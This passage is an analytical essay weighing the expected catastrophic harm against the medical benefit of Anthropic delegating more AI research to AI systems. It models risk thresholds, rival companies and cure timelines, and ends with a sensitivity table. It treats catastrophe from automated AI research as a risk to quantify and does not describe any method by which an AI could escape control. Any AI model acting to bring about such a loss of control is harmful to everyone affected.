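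How far that excuses Anthropic depends on what determines the threshold. If it lies at the same share for every company, a rival that automates all its research will cross it anyway, and restraint by Anthropic only delays the crossing. But if each company's safeguards determine whether it has a threshold and where, the rival has its own separate 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's step still carries 95 percent of its expected harm. Amodei leans toward the second view. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone who believes that can't also say it makes no difference which company takes the step.

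If Anthropic is going to delegate 100 percent of its AI research to AI systems whatever happens, its own later steps can also replace this one. The risk from this step therefore depends on whether the company would ever stop delegating, and at what point.

Anthropic's influence on other companies may matter more than its own share of the risk. Amodei says that other companies become interested in a responsible practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to race. Publishing evidence can also do harm as well as good. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's assessment partly by saying that the details could show others how to go faster.

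### What one more point is worth

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Estimating the value of one percentage point from this requires some very generous assumptions. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in pace, it adds 0.8 years of progress each year. If all of that is credited to the 25 points gained since February, each point adds about 12 days. If cures therefore arrive 12 days sooner and give 20 healthy years to each of the 170,000 people who die each day, one point held for a year is worth about 40 million years of healthy life. The real figure must be lower, since much of the speed-up comes from work that Claude does not lead, and no set of cures would save everyone.

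If the catastrophe would lose 160 billion years, as in the middle row of the hospital example, then by the break-even rule an extra point is worth taking only if its chance of being pivotal is below 40 million / 160 billion, or 0.025 percent. Suppose the choice is between holding the share at 26 percent for a year and holding it at 27, and people will know where the threshold is by the end of the year. On the even belief, the extra point has an expected harm of 80 million years, so it isn't worth taking. On the late belief, it has no expected harm and is worth taking. If the decision-maker is unsure which belief is right, the point is worth taking as long as she gives the even belief less than a 50 percent chance. Above 80 percent, the late belief gives each point an expected harm of 400 million years, ten times the benefit.

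By the same figures, a six-week delay would lose about 143 million years of healthy life if it held back every cure by six weeks. The delay would make up for that loss if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, which is less than the risk added by two more percentage points of delegation if each point carries an equal share. Nobody knows whether fixing 18,000 security issues lowered the chance by that much.

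Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver must stop rather than just slow down. He is right that a slower car still reaches the edge if it keeps going. Slowing AI development helps only if researchers use the extra time to find out where the danger lies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

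The table below starts from the even belief, with no rival and no way back, and changes one input at a time. The inputs that change the comparison most come first. Harm and benefit are in millions of years of healthy life.

| Input changed | Expected harm | Benefit | Verdict on the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | Refuse |
| The threshold, if any, lies between 80 and 100 percent | 0 | 40 | Take it |
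| The catastrophe costs each person one year, not twenty | 4 | 40 | Take it |
| The benefit is a tenth as large | 80 | 4 | Refuse |
| The chance of any threshold is 1 percent, not 5 | 16 | 40 | Take it |
| Staff have an even chance of taking the work back in time | 40 | 40 | Too close to call |
| There is a 90 percent chance that a rival would bring about the same harm and benefit | 8 | 4 | Refuse |
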